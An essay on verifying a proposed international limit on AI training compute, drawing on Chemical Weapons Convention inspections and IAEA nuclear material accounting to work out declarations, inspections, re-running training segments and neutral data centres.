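A state that wants to open a declared Schedule 1 facility must tell the OPCW at least 180 days before work starts and give the precise location and a detailed technical description. For the single small-scale facility, the description must include an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. Planned changes need the same notice. Before the facility begins operating, the state must also conclude a facility agreement with the OPCW that sets out in detail how inspections there will work.

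Every year after that, at least 90 days before 1 January, the state files a forecast of each chemical the facility expects to make, with the quantity, the purpose and, for the smaller facilities, the time of year. Within 90 days after the year ends, the state reports the amounts made, used, shipped, received and left in store, the purpose of the use, and the listed precursors used in production. An inspector can then check that the amounts balance. A facility that began the year with 2 kg, made 5 kg, used 4 kg and shipped 1 kg should have 2 kg left.

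A state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another party, both governments must normally notify the OPCW 30 days beforehand, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. Hospitals and laboratories use minute amounts of saxitoxin for diagnosis, so the parties may notify the OPCW of a saxitoxin transfer of 5 milligrams or less as late as the time of the transfer.

### What inspectors must confirm

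At the single small-scale facility, the stated aim of inspection is mostly arithmetic: inspectors verify that the state has declared its production correctly and has not exceeded a tonne. At the smaller declared facilities, paragraph 28 of Part VI gives them three things to confirm:

1. The facility makes no Schedule 1 chemicals other than the declared ones.
2. The state has declared the quantities correctly, and they are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose".
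3. Nobody has diverted the chemical or used it for something else.

Suppose a drug company declares that it makes 3 kg of nitrogen mustard a year for a skin cancer gel. Inspectors would first check that the equipment and samples show no other agent. They would then check the declared 3 kg against the company's production records and against the amount the gel requires. If each tube contained 10 milligrams and the company sold 100,000 tubes a year, the gel would account for 1 kg. Even if the declaration were accurate, the facility would fail unless the company could explain the other 2 kg, perhaps by losses in production or a planned expansion. Finally, inspectors would follow the chemical from the reaction vessel to the tubes to check that none of it had gone elsewhere.

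The check on need is the most useful part of this for AI because it lets inspectors object to even an honest declaration. It works for the drug company because the amount of nitrogen mustard in a tube of gel is known.

### Late declarations

Roughly a quarter of states with something to declare submit their annual declarations late. The OPCW (2025) counted 88 states that had declared activities for 2023 by the end of 2024, and 68 of them (77%) had met the deadline. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows the same rate for 2024, with 69 of 90 on time. For 2025, 66 states with something to declare met the deadline of 31 March 2026.

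Much of this lateness is trivial. Of the 21 states that were late for 2024, ten filed within a month, and Belgium, Iraq and Latvia missed the deadline by a day. But six took more than three months. Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. Serbia, which has a Schedule 1 facility, reported on 22 July 2025, nearly seven months after the end of 2024.

States are more punctual with forecasts. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) lists 21 of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities as on time for 2026, and the other three followed within five weeks. Only two of the 37 states that forecast Schedule 2 or 3 activities for 2026 were late, both by a few days. The states that submit forecasts mostly have large chemical industries and experienced national offices, which may explain the difference.

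States that submit declarations late face mild pressure. Under a 2007 decision, the Director-General sends the Executive Council a series of reports, including the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). The Council also asked states that expect difficulties to warn the OPCW early, and Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore did so before the 2026 deadline.

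Timely filing is also weak evidence that declarations are complete, since the OPCW can only count a state as late if it knows that the state has something to declare. Russia declared transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2024, but it is not among the 24 states with declared Schedule 1 facilities. Its record on forecasts would look the same whether it makes no such chemicals above the laboratory limit, and so has no forecast to submit, or secretly exceeds that limit.

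### A medical model under Schedule 1 rules

Suppose a company wants to train a model on scans, laboratory results and doctors' notes so that it can suggest diagnoses for a clinician to check. The company says it needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in the MIRI draft, so it needs an exemption. The draft requires only unspecified "oversight" for exemptions, which negotiators could define using a procedure modelled on Schedule 1.

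Schedule 1 has a closed list of purposes, while the MIRI draft's list is open-ended. The single word "medical" is enough in Part VI because the state also has to name the chemical. For an AI model, "medical" covers anything from reading X-rays to running a general assistant for doctors, so the application would have to name the task, inputs, outputs and users.

At least 180 days before training, the company's government would declare the site to the technical body, giving its location, the number and type of chips, and diagrams of the network and storage. Under the draft, the chips would already be on the register of clusters, but the register lists only what exists and where. The new declaration would add the cluster's purpose.

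Negotiators could also copy the limit on reaction vessels by capping the size of the cluster. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half of peak speed would finish the run in about 117 days, but would need more than six years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A cap would not prevent every violation, though, because those 1,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for everyone else, in about 23 days. Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing from week to week.

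An agreement could require each state to carry out all its exempted training at one site, modelled on the single small-scale facility in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors would get to know the site, and a large training run anywhere else would be a violation whatever its purpose. Competing companies would dislike sharing a building, but cloud providers already run rival firms' work in the same data centres.

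Before the year begins, the government would forecast its planned runs, listing the compute, purpose and dates of each. The forecast would also need a yearly total. Developers often make many trial runs before the final one, and some large runs fail. Because the MIRI draft sets its limits run by run, a company with permission for runs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP could claim that several had failed and keep a model from each. A yearly cap, like the Convention's limit of one tonne acquired per year, could prevent that.

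An annual forecast may be too rigid for a field that changes within months. The rules for Schedules 2 and 3 let a state add an activity as late as five days before it begins, and a similar rule might suit runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. For exempted runs above the ban threshold, six months' notice seems tolerable, since medical products often take years to reach patients.

The company would have to show why the job needs a ceiling of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and reviewers would probably start by comparing the request with the compute other systems used.

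| System | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | The request is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (Google DeepMind, 2021) | Predicts protein structures | Below 10^22 | More than 500 times |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale, 2024) | Models and designs proteins | About 1.1 × 10^24 | Almost 5 times |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | General language model | About 2.5 × 10^24 | 2 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | General language model | About 3 × 10^24 | 1.7 times |

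The figure for AlphaFold 2 is an upper bound. It assumes that the 128 cores of Google's specialised chips ran at full speed for all of the roughly eleven days of training its developers describe. AlphaFold 2 would not even have needed a report under the MIRI draft. ESM3, which has the highest figure of the specialised systems here, is slightly above the ban threshold. The amount requested exceeds the figures for both general language models, so it doesn't look much like a request for a narrow system.

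This is a reason to ask questions but hardly a reason to refuse. Four systems are a small sample, many developers do not publish their compute, and a comparison with past systems would always count against the first company to find that a larger model diagnoses better. The protein models also show that a narrow system can have its own risks, since a protein design tool might help someone design a toxin.

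Reviewers should also ask why the company wants to train from scratch. Google researchers made Med-PaLM, which answers medical questions, by adapting a version of PaLM with very little further training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them openly available. The draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training on such models, which is one-fiftieth of the company's request. Under a strict reading of "limited to what can be justified", the company would have to try adapting an existing model first.

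But the smaller training run could easily produce the more general system. A model adapted from a general one keeps much of its ability to write code or plan, while a model trained from scratch on medical data might never acquire that ability. A rule that the holder should use as little as possible always reduces the danger from nerve agents, but applied to AI it could push medical developers towards general-purpose models.

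Before work begins, the company's government and the technical body would agree in writing how inspectors will check this run. The agreement would specify which logs the inspectors see, how they can examine patient data without copying it, and which changes to the training plan need fresh permission. The MIRI draft has a similar provision for smaller runs, under which the technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance. The agreement should also cover the finished model. The Convention's rules on transfers suggest requiring notice before anyone sends the model to another country and a ban on passing it on, though a model file is much easier to send unnoticed than a chemical.

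With 180 days of notice and 117 of training, the company would have its model about ten months after the declaration, if nobody objected. Giving notice before the run is important because a report afterwards would come too late. Under the Convention's timetable, a run that finished in January could go unreported until the end of March the following year, and about a quarter of states would miss even that date. If companies need a declaration from their government before they can train, a government that files late mostly delays its own companies.

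### Is FLOP as good a measure as tonnes?

Compute is practical to count and has roughly tracked ability. Scher and colleagues argue that, as of mid-2025, more general and capable models took correspondingly larger training runs. Developers can make each operation less demanding by training with less precise numbers. The draft's definition of FLOP closes this loophole by counting either the total operations or the equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

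However, compute is a less direct measure of danger than weight. Two tonnes of sarin can do roughly twice the harm of one, and that will still be true in twenty years. The relation between compute and ability is an empirical pattern that shifts as training methods improve.

The Convention's declaration thresholds also depend on the chemical, ranging from 100 g for a civilian laboratory making nerve agents to 200 tonnes for most organic chemicals. The MIRI draft applies one scale to all training, whatever the data, and then lets officials grant exceptions. A closer copy of the Convention would set different limits for different kinds of data. Training on camera and sensor data for driving could have a higher limit than training on text, and training on text and code together could have a lower one. Officials would then have fewer exemptions to decide case by case. Developers would have a reason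 to misdescribe their data, but inspectors can examine data before a run starts, and mislabelling data is a more concrete violation than misstating a purpose.

AI regulators have an advantage over chemical inspectors, because a violator usually gains less by splitting a large project into small ones. Somebody who collects 100 g of VX from each of ten laboratories has a kilogram, but ten small models are not equivalent to one model trained with ten times the compute. The exception is training one model in stages. The draft's limit on post-training applies to each run, so on a literal reading a developer could train the same model further in ten successive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors might treat these as a single run, but the text does not require it. A running total for each model, including the compute used for any earlier model it was built from, would remove this ambiguity. It would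 also stop the medical company from presenting an adapted general model as a small project.

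## Inspecting chemical plants

OPCW inspectors visit about 200 chemical plants a year to compare what governments have declared with what the plants do. Most visits take about a day, and the inspectors spend much of it reading invoices. The Convention's negotiators needed inspections that could detect cheating but that honest companies with secrets to protect would tolerate. Inspectors of exempted AI would mostly deal with the same kind of company.

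### One inspection from start to finish

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains to British firms how an inspection works. Suppose a British factory uses 40 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor on Schedule 2, to make ink for ballpoint pens.

The OPCW chooses sites with algorithms that weigh how risky a site looks from its declaration and when inspectors last went there. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities, the choice is random but weighted, partly to spread visits fairly among countries. The Verification Annex allows at most two routine inspections a year at any Schedule 2 site, Schedule 3 site or other chemical production facility. It also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities combined. The limit is three plus 5% of the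 number of those sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such sites can therefore receive four inspections a year, and a country with 340 or more can receive 20.

A Schedule 2 plant such as the ink factory gets 48 hours' notice of an inspection. A Schedule 1 facility gets 24 hours' notice before the team lands in the country, and plants in the two lowest categories get 120 hours, or five days. That is long enough to move drums and tidy a laboratory, but probably not to remove every trace of a nerve agent from the pipes.

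Two to four inspectors fly in with their equipment in sealed bags. British officials check the equipment against a list of approved items, and two of the officials and a government scientist stay with the team throughout. The inspectors' written mandate generally requires them to verify that the declared data are consistent, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to prohibited purposes.

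The company first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours on its history, layout, products and safety rules. The inspectors need the briefing because declarations do not cover manufacturing processes, so they arrive knowing little about how the plant works. They may then tour the site before agreeing an inspection plan with the company.

During the physical inspection, the inspectors ask to see the ink line, storage tanks, control rooms, disused plants, waste treatment, warehouses and the first aid room. They are partly looking for indirect signs of weapons production. A factory making nerve agents would need powerful ventilation, gas detectors and a stock of antidotes, so if an ink factory had any of these, its staff would have to explain them.

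After the tour, the inspectors check the site's records for the current year so far, plus the three previous calendar years at Schedule 1 and 2 sites or the last one at other sites. For the ink factory they draw up a mass balance, which compares everything that came in with everything that went out. Suppose the factory began the three years with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 120, put 115 into ink and sent 2 to waste. It should have 8 tonnes left. If the tanks hold 6, the missing 2 tonnes could have made about 2.6 tonnes of mustard gas. The inspectors can check each figure against a separate record. The purchases should match the supplier's invoices, and the 115 tonnes should match the ink sold multiplied by the thiodiglycol in each tonne of ink.

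A mass balance becomes less sensitive as plants get bigger. If the factory's meters are accurate to 1%, the error on its purchases is 1.2 tonnes, so a gap of 2 tonnes is barely detectable. At a plant making 100,000 tonnes of phosgene a year, the same error is 1,000 tonnes. At plants that make unlisted chemicals, inspectors don't draw up a balance and only check the total that the company declared.

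### Sampling, and the final report

Inspectors can also test for scheduled chemicals directly. Site staff draw a sample while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors normally analyse it at or near the plant with their own instruments. They can set the software to show only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so the company's other ingredients stay hidden. Sampling requires about two extra inspectors and a room of about 20 square metres with power and water.

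Perhaps for that reason, inspectors seldom take samples. The OPCW (2025) reported that six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 included sampling. Over the ten years from 2015, 55 of 1,923 did, or just under 3%.

Sampling has found chemicals that declarations left out. In November 2018, during special inspections of a Syrian military research centre at Barzah, OPCW inspectors detected a chemical from a Schedule 2 family that includes ingredients and breakdown products of nerve agents. When inspectors returned six years later, Syrian officials still did not give them the technical information needed to resolve the issue.

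The team drafts its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing at the ink factory. The company and the British officials check the draft for mistakes and trade secrets, and the officials and the inspectors sign it. The officials also make sure the team has erased its computers' hard drives and takes no documents without the company's consent. The final report usually follows within two weeks.

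Inspectors have three ways to record a problem. For a small error, such as an out-of-date address, they recommend that the company supply better information next time. If a company has left out a plant or badly misstated its production, they record an "issue requiring further attention", and the government has to send a corrected declaration. They record an "uncertainty" when missing records or blocked access prevent them from ruling out diversion or the production of Schedule 1 chemicals. Uncertainties are rare, and one is embarrassing for the state because it suggests to every other party that the state is not complying. In Britain the company could also face prosecution.

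### Trade secrets and the American limits

Companies may hide information unrelated to the Convention, a practice known as managed access, but they must still show that they comply. They can cover equipment, remove unrelated papers, log off computers or admit only some of the inspectors to a sensitive area. They can also let inspectors choose a filing cabinet at random, then black out unrelated details in its documents. The UK government advises firms to use these methods sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions.

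This works because the inspectors' questions are narrow. They need to know how much thiodiglycol goes into a batch of ink, but not which dyes go in with it.

The United States wanted more protection than managed access gives. When the Senate approved ratification in 1997, it insisted that no sample collected in the country go to a foreign laboratory, and Congress wrote the rule into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The act also lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the president determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The Convention gives states no such general right, and the UK government tells British firms that a state cannot refuse inspection or sampling.

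The United States requires samples taken there to be analysed in the country, which removes a safeguard. When the OPCW has to analyse a sample away from the site, it can send it to two approved laboratories that work independently of each other. It did this in 2024 with a grenade shell and soil from a Ukrainian trench, and both laboratories found a tear gas. At the end of that year the OPCW had 30 approved laboratories in 25 states for environmental samples, but it could send American samples only to those in the United States.

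The restriction probably matters little in routine visits, since inspectors rarely take samples and, when they do, analyse them on site if they can. It could matter a great deal in a dispute, because other governments would have to trust an American laboratory's findings about an American plant. Any other party could claim the same privileges, and the United States would be badly placed to object.

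### How often inspectors come, and what they find

At the end of 2024, 5,072 sites in 80 states were open to routine inspection. The 200 inspections that year took 2,223 inspector days. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 25 years, but the interval varies widely by type of site.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average gap at that rate | Inspector days per visit |
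|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years | 8 |

The inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024. They raised issues requiring further attention in 11 inspections and recommended better information in 108, more than half of the total. They also found that three of the other chemical production facilities should not have been open to inspection, because their declarations contained mistakes.

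So the typical inspection finds a clerical error. One would expect this if declared plants obey the rules, but also if anyone planning a violation avoids declared plants. Inspectors visit only about 3% of other chemical production facilities in a year and look back only to the previous calendar year, so the chance that they ever check a particular plant's records for a particular year is around 6%.

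Comparing import and export declarations could make up for some of this, but the two often disagree. For 2023, states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of them, or 70%. Probably few of these conceal weapons work, so an inspector looking for one suspicious shipment would have to find it among hundreds of ordinary mismatches.

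The OPCW again carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They took place in 39 states and covered 11 Schedule 1 sites, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 other facilities. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) puts the total since 1997 at 4,891 by the end of August 2025. Inspectors completed another 91 between the Council's October session and 10 March 2026. Including September's inspections, the total probably reached about 5,000 in March, and it would be near 5,170 at the end of 2026 if the OPCW carried out all 210 inspections planned for the year. The Director-General warned in March that this might not be feasible, citing worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

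### Which plants to visit

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021 and has only partly recovered. India pressed for a return to 241 in 2027 in *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement on the OPCW's budget, and the OPCW now plans this. The UK government also supported restoring the old number in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). But 241 inspections a year would only shorten the average gap between inspections from 25 years to 21, so the choice of plants probably matters more than the number of visits.

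States disagree about which plants inspectors should visit. Some want more visits to plants that make chemicals on the treaty's schedules, since two-thirds of visits now go to plants that make none. Others reply that a plant's equipment matters more than what it made last year. A pesticide plant that runs many reactions in the same vessels could switch to a nerve agent more easily than a huge phosgene plant built for a single process.

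Inspection time already follows the schedules quite closely. In 2024 the OPCW spent about eight inspector days for every Schedule 1 site open to inspection, about three for every Schedule 2 site, and about a quarter of a day for every site in the two lowest categories. In 2025 inspectors made seven more visits to Schedule 2 sites and seven fewer to other facilities.

The weak point is how the OPCW chooses which of the 4,441 other facilities to inspect. Its software works from declarations, which give product groups and broad ranges of output but almost no detail about vessels and pipework. So the plants whose equipment would most worry an inspector may look the same in the declarations as plants that would need a long conversion before they could make a nerve agent. The national limit makes this worse in the countries with the largest industries. In India, 20 visits a year would reach about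 3% of the 602 facilities declared for 2023, however suspicious some of them looked.

States know about these problems, and their 2024 consultations covered the method for assessing risk at Schedule 2 sites and the results of the selection method for other facilities. They also discussed giving plants more notice, which would make visits easier to arrange but less of a surprise.

An AI regime would have better information for choosing which sites to inspect, because the MIRI draft's register of chip clusters would show the technical body how much computing each site could do. It would also have far fewer exempted sites to visit, so it should not need to choose among them by lottery. If there were 28, the number of Schedule 1 facilities, and each was inspected twice a year at 21 inspector days per visit, the inspections would take about 1,200 inspector days a year. That is roughly half of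 what the OPCW uses to inspect the whole chemical industry.

### Repeating part of a training run

Inspectors can sample a tank to find out what it contains without relying on the plant's records. Inspectors of AI systems could similarly repeat part of a training run to check whether the declared code and data produce the declared model. This could give them better evidence than chemical inspectors have, because nobody can repeat a factory's production from last year.

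Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Suppose the medical company from the previous section divides its run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP into 1,000 segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. Afterwards the inspectors pick 50 segments at random. For each one, they load the checkpoint from the start of the segment, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. On the company's 1,000 H100 chips, working at half of peak speed, rerunning all 50 segments would take about six days.

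If the company had secretly trained on something else in 50 of the 1,000 segments, the inspectors would have a 93% chance of picking at least one of them. A smaller deception is harder to catch. If the company hid 10^23 FLOP of training on computer code, as much as the MIRI draft allows for post-training, it would fill 20 segments, and the inspectors would miss all of them about 35% of the time. Repeating 150 segments would cut this to about 4%, but would take nearly 18 days of computing.

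According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the inspectors would have to establish that the declared work produces the declared result (faithfulness) and that nobody could in practice have produced the same record without doing that work (uniqueness). Without uniqueness, a company might build a false record backwards from the model it wanted to show, choosing the order of the data to fit.

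Inspectors can make such a forgery harder in two ways. They can require the company to train on its data in a verifiably random order, so that it can't choose the order itself. They can also account for the site's chips, because a company that used nearly all of them for its declared run has little computing power left for a forgery.

A re-run segment will often match the original only approximately, because chips that work in parallel can round numbers slightly differently each time. Inspectors have to accept small differences, and a careful cheat may be able to hide violations within that tolerance. Re-running also depends on the company recording its work as it goes. A chemical plant that gets 120 hours' notice may still have residue in its pipes, but a company can delete a dataset in minutes and leave nothing to sample.

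### The scheme in Harack and colleagues

Re-running requires the code, the data and the checkpoints, which developers badly want to keep to themselves. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), propose a way to check them without showing them to the inspectors. Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, is one of the authors. Their scheme has four steps:

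1. While the company's chips are working, trusted hardware produces cryptographic commitments to the code, data and parameters. A commitment is a short string that reveals nothing about the material but no longer matches if anyone changes it.
2. The company sends the material, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and jointly control.
3. The data centre checks the material against the commitments, so the company cannot substitute a cleaner version.
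4. The data centre runs the inspectors' tests, which may themselves be secret, and releases only the results.

Rerunning a random share of segments could be one of these tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise suggests using a data centre that both sides trust to confirm that a declared workload took place.

Harack and colleagues see two ways to produce the commitments. The quicker one relies on "confidential computing", a feature of some leading AI chips that keeps data private during a computation and lets others check what the chip ran. The other adds new recording devices to the network equipment around the chips. These devices are simple enough for both sides to examine, and designing and building them might take only months of concentrated work, whereas new safeguards inside the chips would take years to spread. In either case, both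 sides would have to inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

The scheme does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. They are most doubtful about the neutral data centre, because nobody has publicly shown how to secure one against the most capable states, and they think much of the field depends on whether it is feasible. However, they deliberately assumed hard conditions, including secret military uses of AI and training spread over many small sites. A company that makes diagnostic software for hospitals should be easier to check than an intelligence agency.

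Under the scheme, inspectors of the medical company's exempted run could establish that this code, run on these data with this much computing, produced this model. They could review the code to see whether the company kept to approved techniques, and the data to see whether it trained on scans and doctors' notes or on something else. These checks would cover most of what the declaration claims about training. To show that the company did nothing else, inspectors would also have to account for the remaining chip time.

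Someone would still have to judge whether the data fit the purpose. Harack and colleagues leave open whether automated checks would be enough or whether people should step in, perhaps only when the results are ambiguous. A program can measure what share of a dataset is computer code, but experts would probably have to read some of the general text to judge whether a diagnostic model needs it.

The same method could check a model in use. A hospital network could commit to the model's inputs and outputs, and inspectors could re-run a random selection of scans to confirm that the chips were running the declared model. Inspectors could also require a declared training history for any model used on a large scale, so that nobody could swap in an undeclared one. However, these checks would miss a copy of the model running on chips that inspectors do not know about.

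### Model weights and trade secrets

A model's weights, the parameters set by training, are harder to protect than a factory's secrets. A rival who learned the ink factory's recipe would still need a factory, staff and customers, but one who copied the medical company's weights would have the finished product and need only the chips to run it. If the rival were a government, it would also have a model that the treaty allowed somebody else to train under supervision.

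Managed access also depends on being able to hide trade secrets without hiding what inspectors need to see. The ink factory can cover its dye-mixing equipment and leave the thiodiglycol tanks in view. This is harder with an AI model because the secret and the evidence are largely in the same file, the model's weights. If the company withholds the weights altogether, inspectors can still query the model, but they can't confirm that it came from the declared training run.

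For this reason Harack and colleagues bring the tests to the weights, inside a place where neither side can read the other's material. Chemical inspectors do something similar on a small scale when they set an instrument to report only scheduled chemicals. With AI, the inspectors also have secrets to protect, because a developer who knew the tests could train a model to pass them. The developer would want assurance that a secret test was not a disguised way of copying its weights. Harack and colleagues hope that both sides could review each other's test code under the same protection, but they do not claim to have fully solved the problem.

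An agency that holds such material also becomes a target. The OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between October 2025 and March 2026 and stopped one advanced malware campaign. Its most sensitive industrial files describe how companies make chemicals. An inspectorate that kept copies of model weights would attract much more determined thieves, which is a good reason to keep only the commitments and the test results.

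The American limits would be a serious obstacle here. Harack and colleagues think a neutral country may be among the best places for the data centre, partly because either side would worry about a site on the other's territory. But Congress refused to let chemical samples from American factories go to foreign laboratories, and this scheme would have American companies send their most valuable files abroad, though encrypted. A jointly controlled data centre on American soil would avoid that objection, but other governments would then worry about what the host could do to it. Each side might therefore keep the right to wipe the machines if it feared an attack.

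A bolder option is to train exempted models in the neutral data centre from the start. Their weights would then never have to leave the building for inspection, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. A government that abandoned the treaty would also lose access to the chips it had placed there. This would be an international version of the single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals. Companies would probably resist it even more than a shared national site.

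## Accounting for nuclear material, and for computing power

Inspectors who re-run parts of a declared training run can show that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To rule out other work, they have to account for all the computing the site could have done. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem with plutonium and uranium since the 1970s. They draw up a balance like the one for the ink factory's thiodiglycol and ask about any difference. The same arithmetic shows how accurate an account of computing power would have to be.

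### Books, seals and cameras

Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Such an agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, with full checks starting once uranium is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel. The agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The main method under the model is accounting, supported by containment and surveillance (mostly seals and cameras).

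The IAEA uses each plant's design to divide it into material balance areas, where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves, and the stock inside when they need to. A fuel factory might have one area for loose uranium powder and another for finished fuel rods. If a state wants to protect a commercially sensitive step, it can ask for a special balance area around it, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and out without seeing the step itself.

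Plant operators keep records of their nuclear material, and their government reports to the IAEA. The government must report each change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. About once a year, the operator counts, weighs and samples all the nuclear material on hand, and the government reports the resulting balance within 30 days. IAEA inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, count and weigh material themselves, take duplicate samples and check the operator's instruments.

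The annual ceiling on routine inspection rises with the square root of the amount of material a plant handles. For a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the ceiling is about 2,700 inspector days, more than the OPCW spent on the whole chemical industry in 2024.

Accounting is easiest where nuclear material can be counted as separate items. At most reactors, the fuel arrives and leaves as numbered assemblies that stay intact, so inspectors can count them, and the books should balance exactly. Accounting is much harder at plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it (dissolve used fuel to separate the plutonium). There the material moves through pipes and tanks as gas, liquid or powder, and inspectors depend on measurements that are never exact.

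Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. The more advanced seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of optical fibre and logs each opening and closing. At reactors that refuel without shutting down, radiation detectors count the fuel bundles as they come out. Inspectors who have measured the contents of a store once can rely on an intact seal instead of measuring again. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, they need not assume theft, because they can measure the material again.

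### How much, and how soon

The significant quantity is one of two numbers that determine how hard inspectors have to look. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives it as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose during manufacture, so they are not critical masses, the minimum amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

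The other is the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs and has made all the non-nuclear parts. They exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary sets detection goals based roughly on these times.

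| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide powder | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
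| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Used fuel has a longer detection goal because it is intensely radioactive and a state would first have to extract the plutonium. Low-enriched uranium has the longest, because a state would still have to enrich it. For metal, however, the goal is longer than the time needed to convert it into bomb parts. An inspectorate that met its monthly goal could still discover a theft two or three weeks after the state had finished the parts. The IAEA may also accept longer goals in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

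The goals mainly concern abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once. A state could instead take a few grams at a time, which inspectors would look for in the annual balance.

### Closing the balance

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors work out the material unaccounted for:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

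Suppose a reprocessing plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, separates 8,000 kg from used fuel, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 130 kg. It should have 150 kg left, so 20 kg is unaccounted for. That is two and a half significant quantities, but it may only mean that the plant's measurements were slightly off.

To judge a gap in the accounts, inspectors need to know how large the errors usually are. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant balances its accounts, and 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant. It set the 1% figure in the 1970s from operating experience. At the reprocessing plant, 1% of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, so a gap of 20 kg is ordinary.

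Inspectors therefore need a threshold above which they investigate. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years when no material is missing, the threshold is about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A loss of 132 kg would be detected only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.65 standard deviations, for a total of about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

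The IAEA counts a detection probability of 90% as high, and at that level the smallest detectable loss is still about 234 kg. Stealing one significant quantity (8 kg) from this plant would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. With a 1% error, an annual balance can reliably reveal a loss of 8 kg only at plants that handle up to about 240 kg a year.

The IAEA has had to allow for this uncertainty in its conclusions. Under INFCIRC/153, its technical conclusion for each balance area gives the amount of material unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy.

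### More frequent balances

The main way to reduce the problem is to close the books more often. Some large plants use near-real-time accountancy. Their operators continuously record what enters and leaves each part of the process, estimate what is inside the equipment, and give the IAEA the data, including the uncertainty of each measurement. If the plant closed its books every month, it would handle about 667 kg per period, and a 1% error would be 6.7 kg. Inspectors could then detect an abrupt loss of about 22 kg, just under three significant quantities. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it ignores errors in estimating what is inside the equipment.

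Monthly balances help less against slow theft. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out over a year and the total standard deviation is about 23 kg, so a loss of 76 kg spread over twelve months would be detectable. But if the error comes from a wrongly calibrated tank, every month is off in the same direction and the total standard deviation is 80 kg again. Inspectors therefore give operators standard samples to measure and check how they calibrate their equipment.

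Seals, cameras and radiation monitors make up for much of the uncertainty that material accounting leaves. A state might hide the loss of 50 kg within the measurement error, but it would still have to get the material out of the building past the detectors. Inspectors can calculate how likely a material balance is to reveal a given loss, but it is much harder to estimate the chance that a camera will. At a large reprocessing plant, confidence that nobody has taken a bomb's worth of material therefore depends a good deal on equipment whose reliability is harder to quantify.

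### A ledger for computing power

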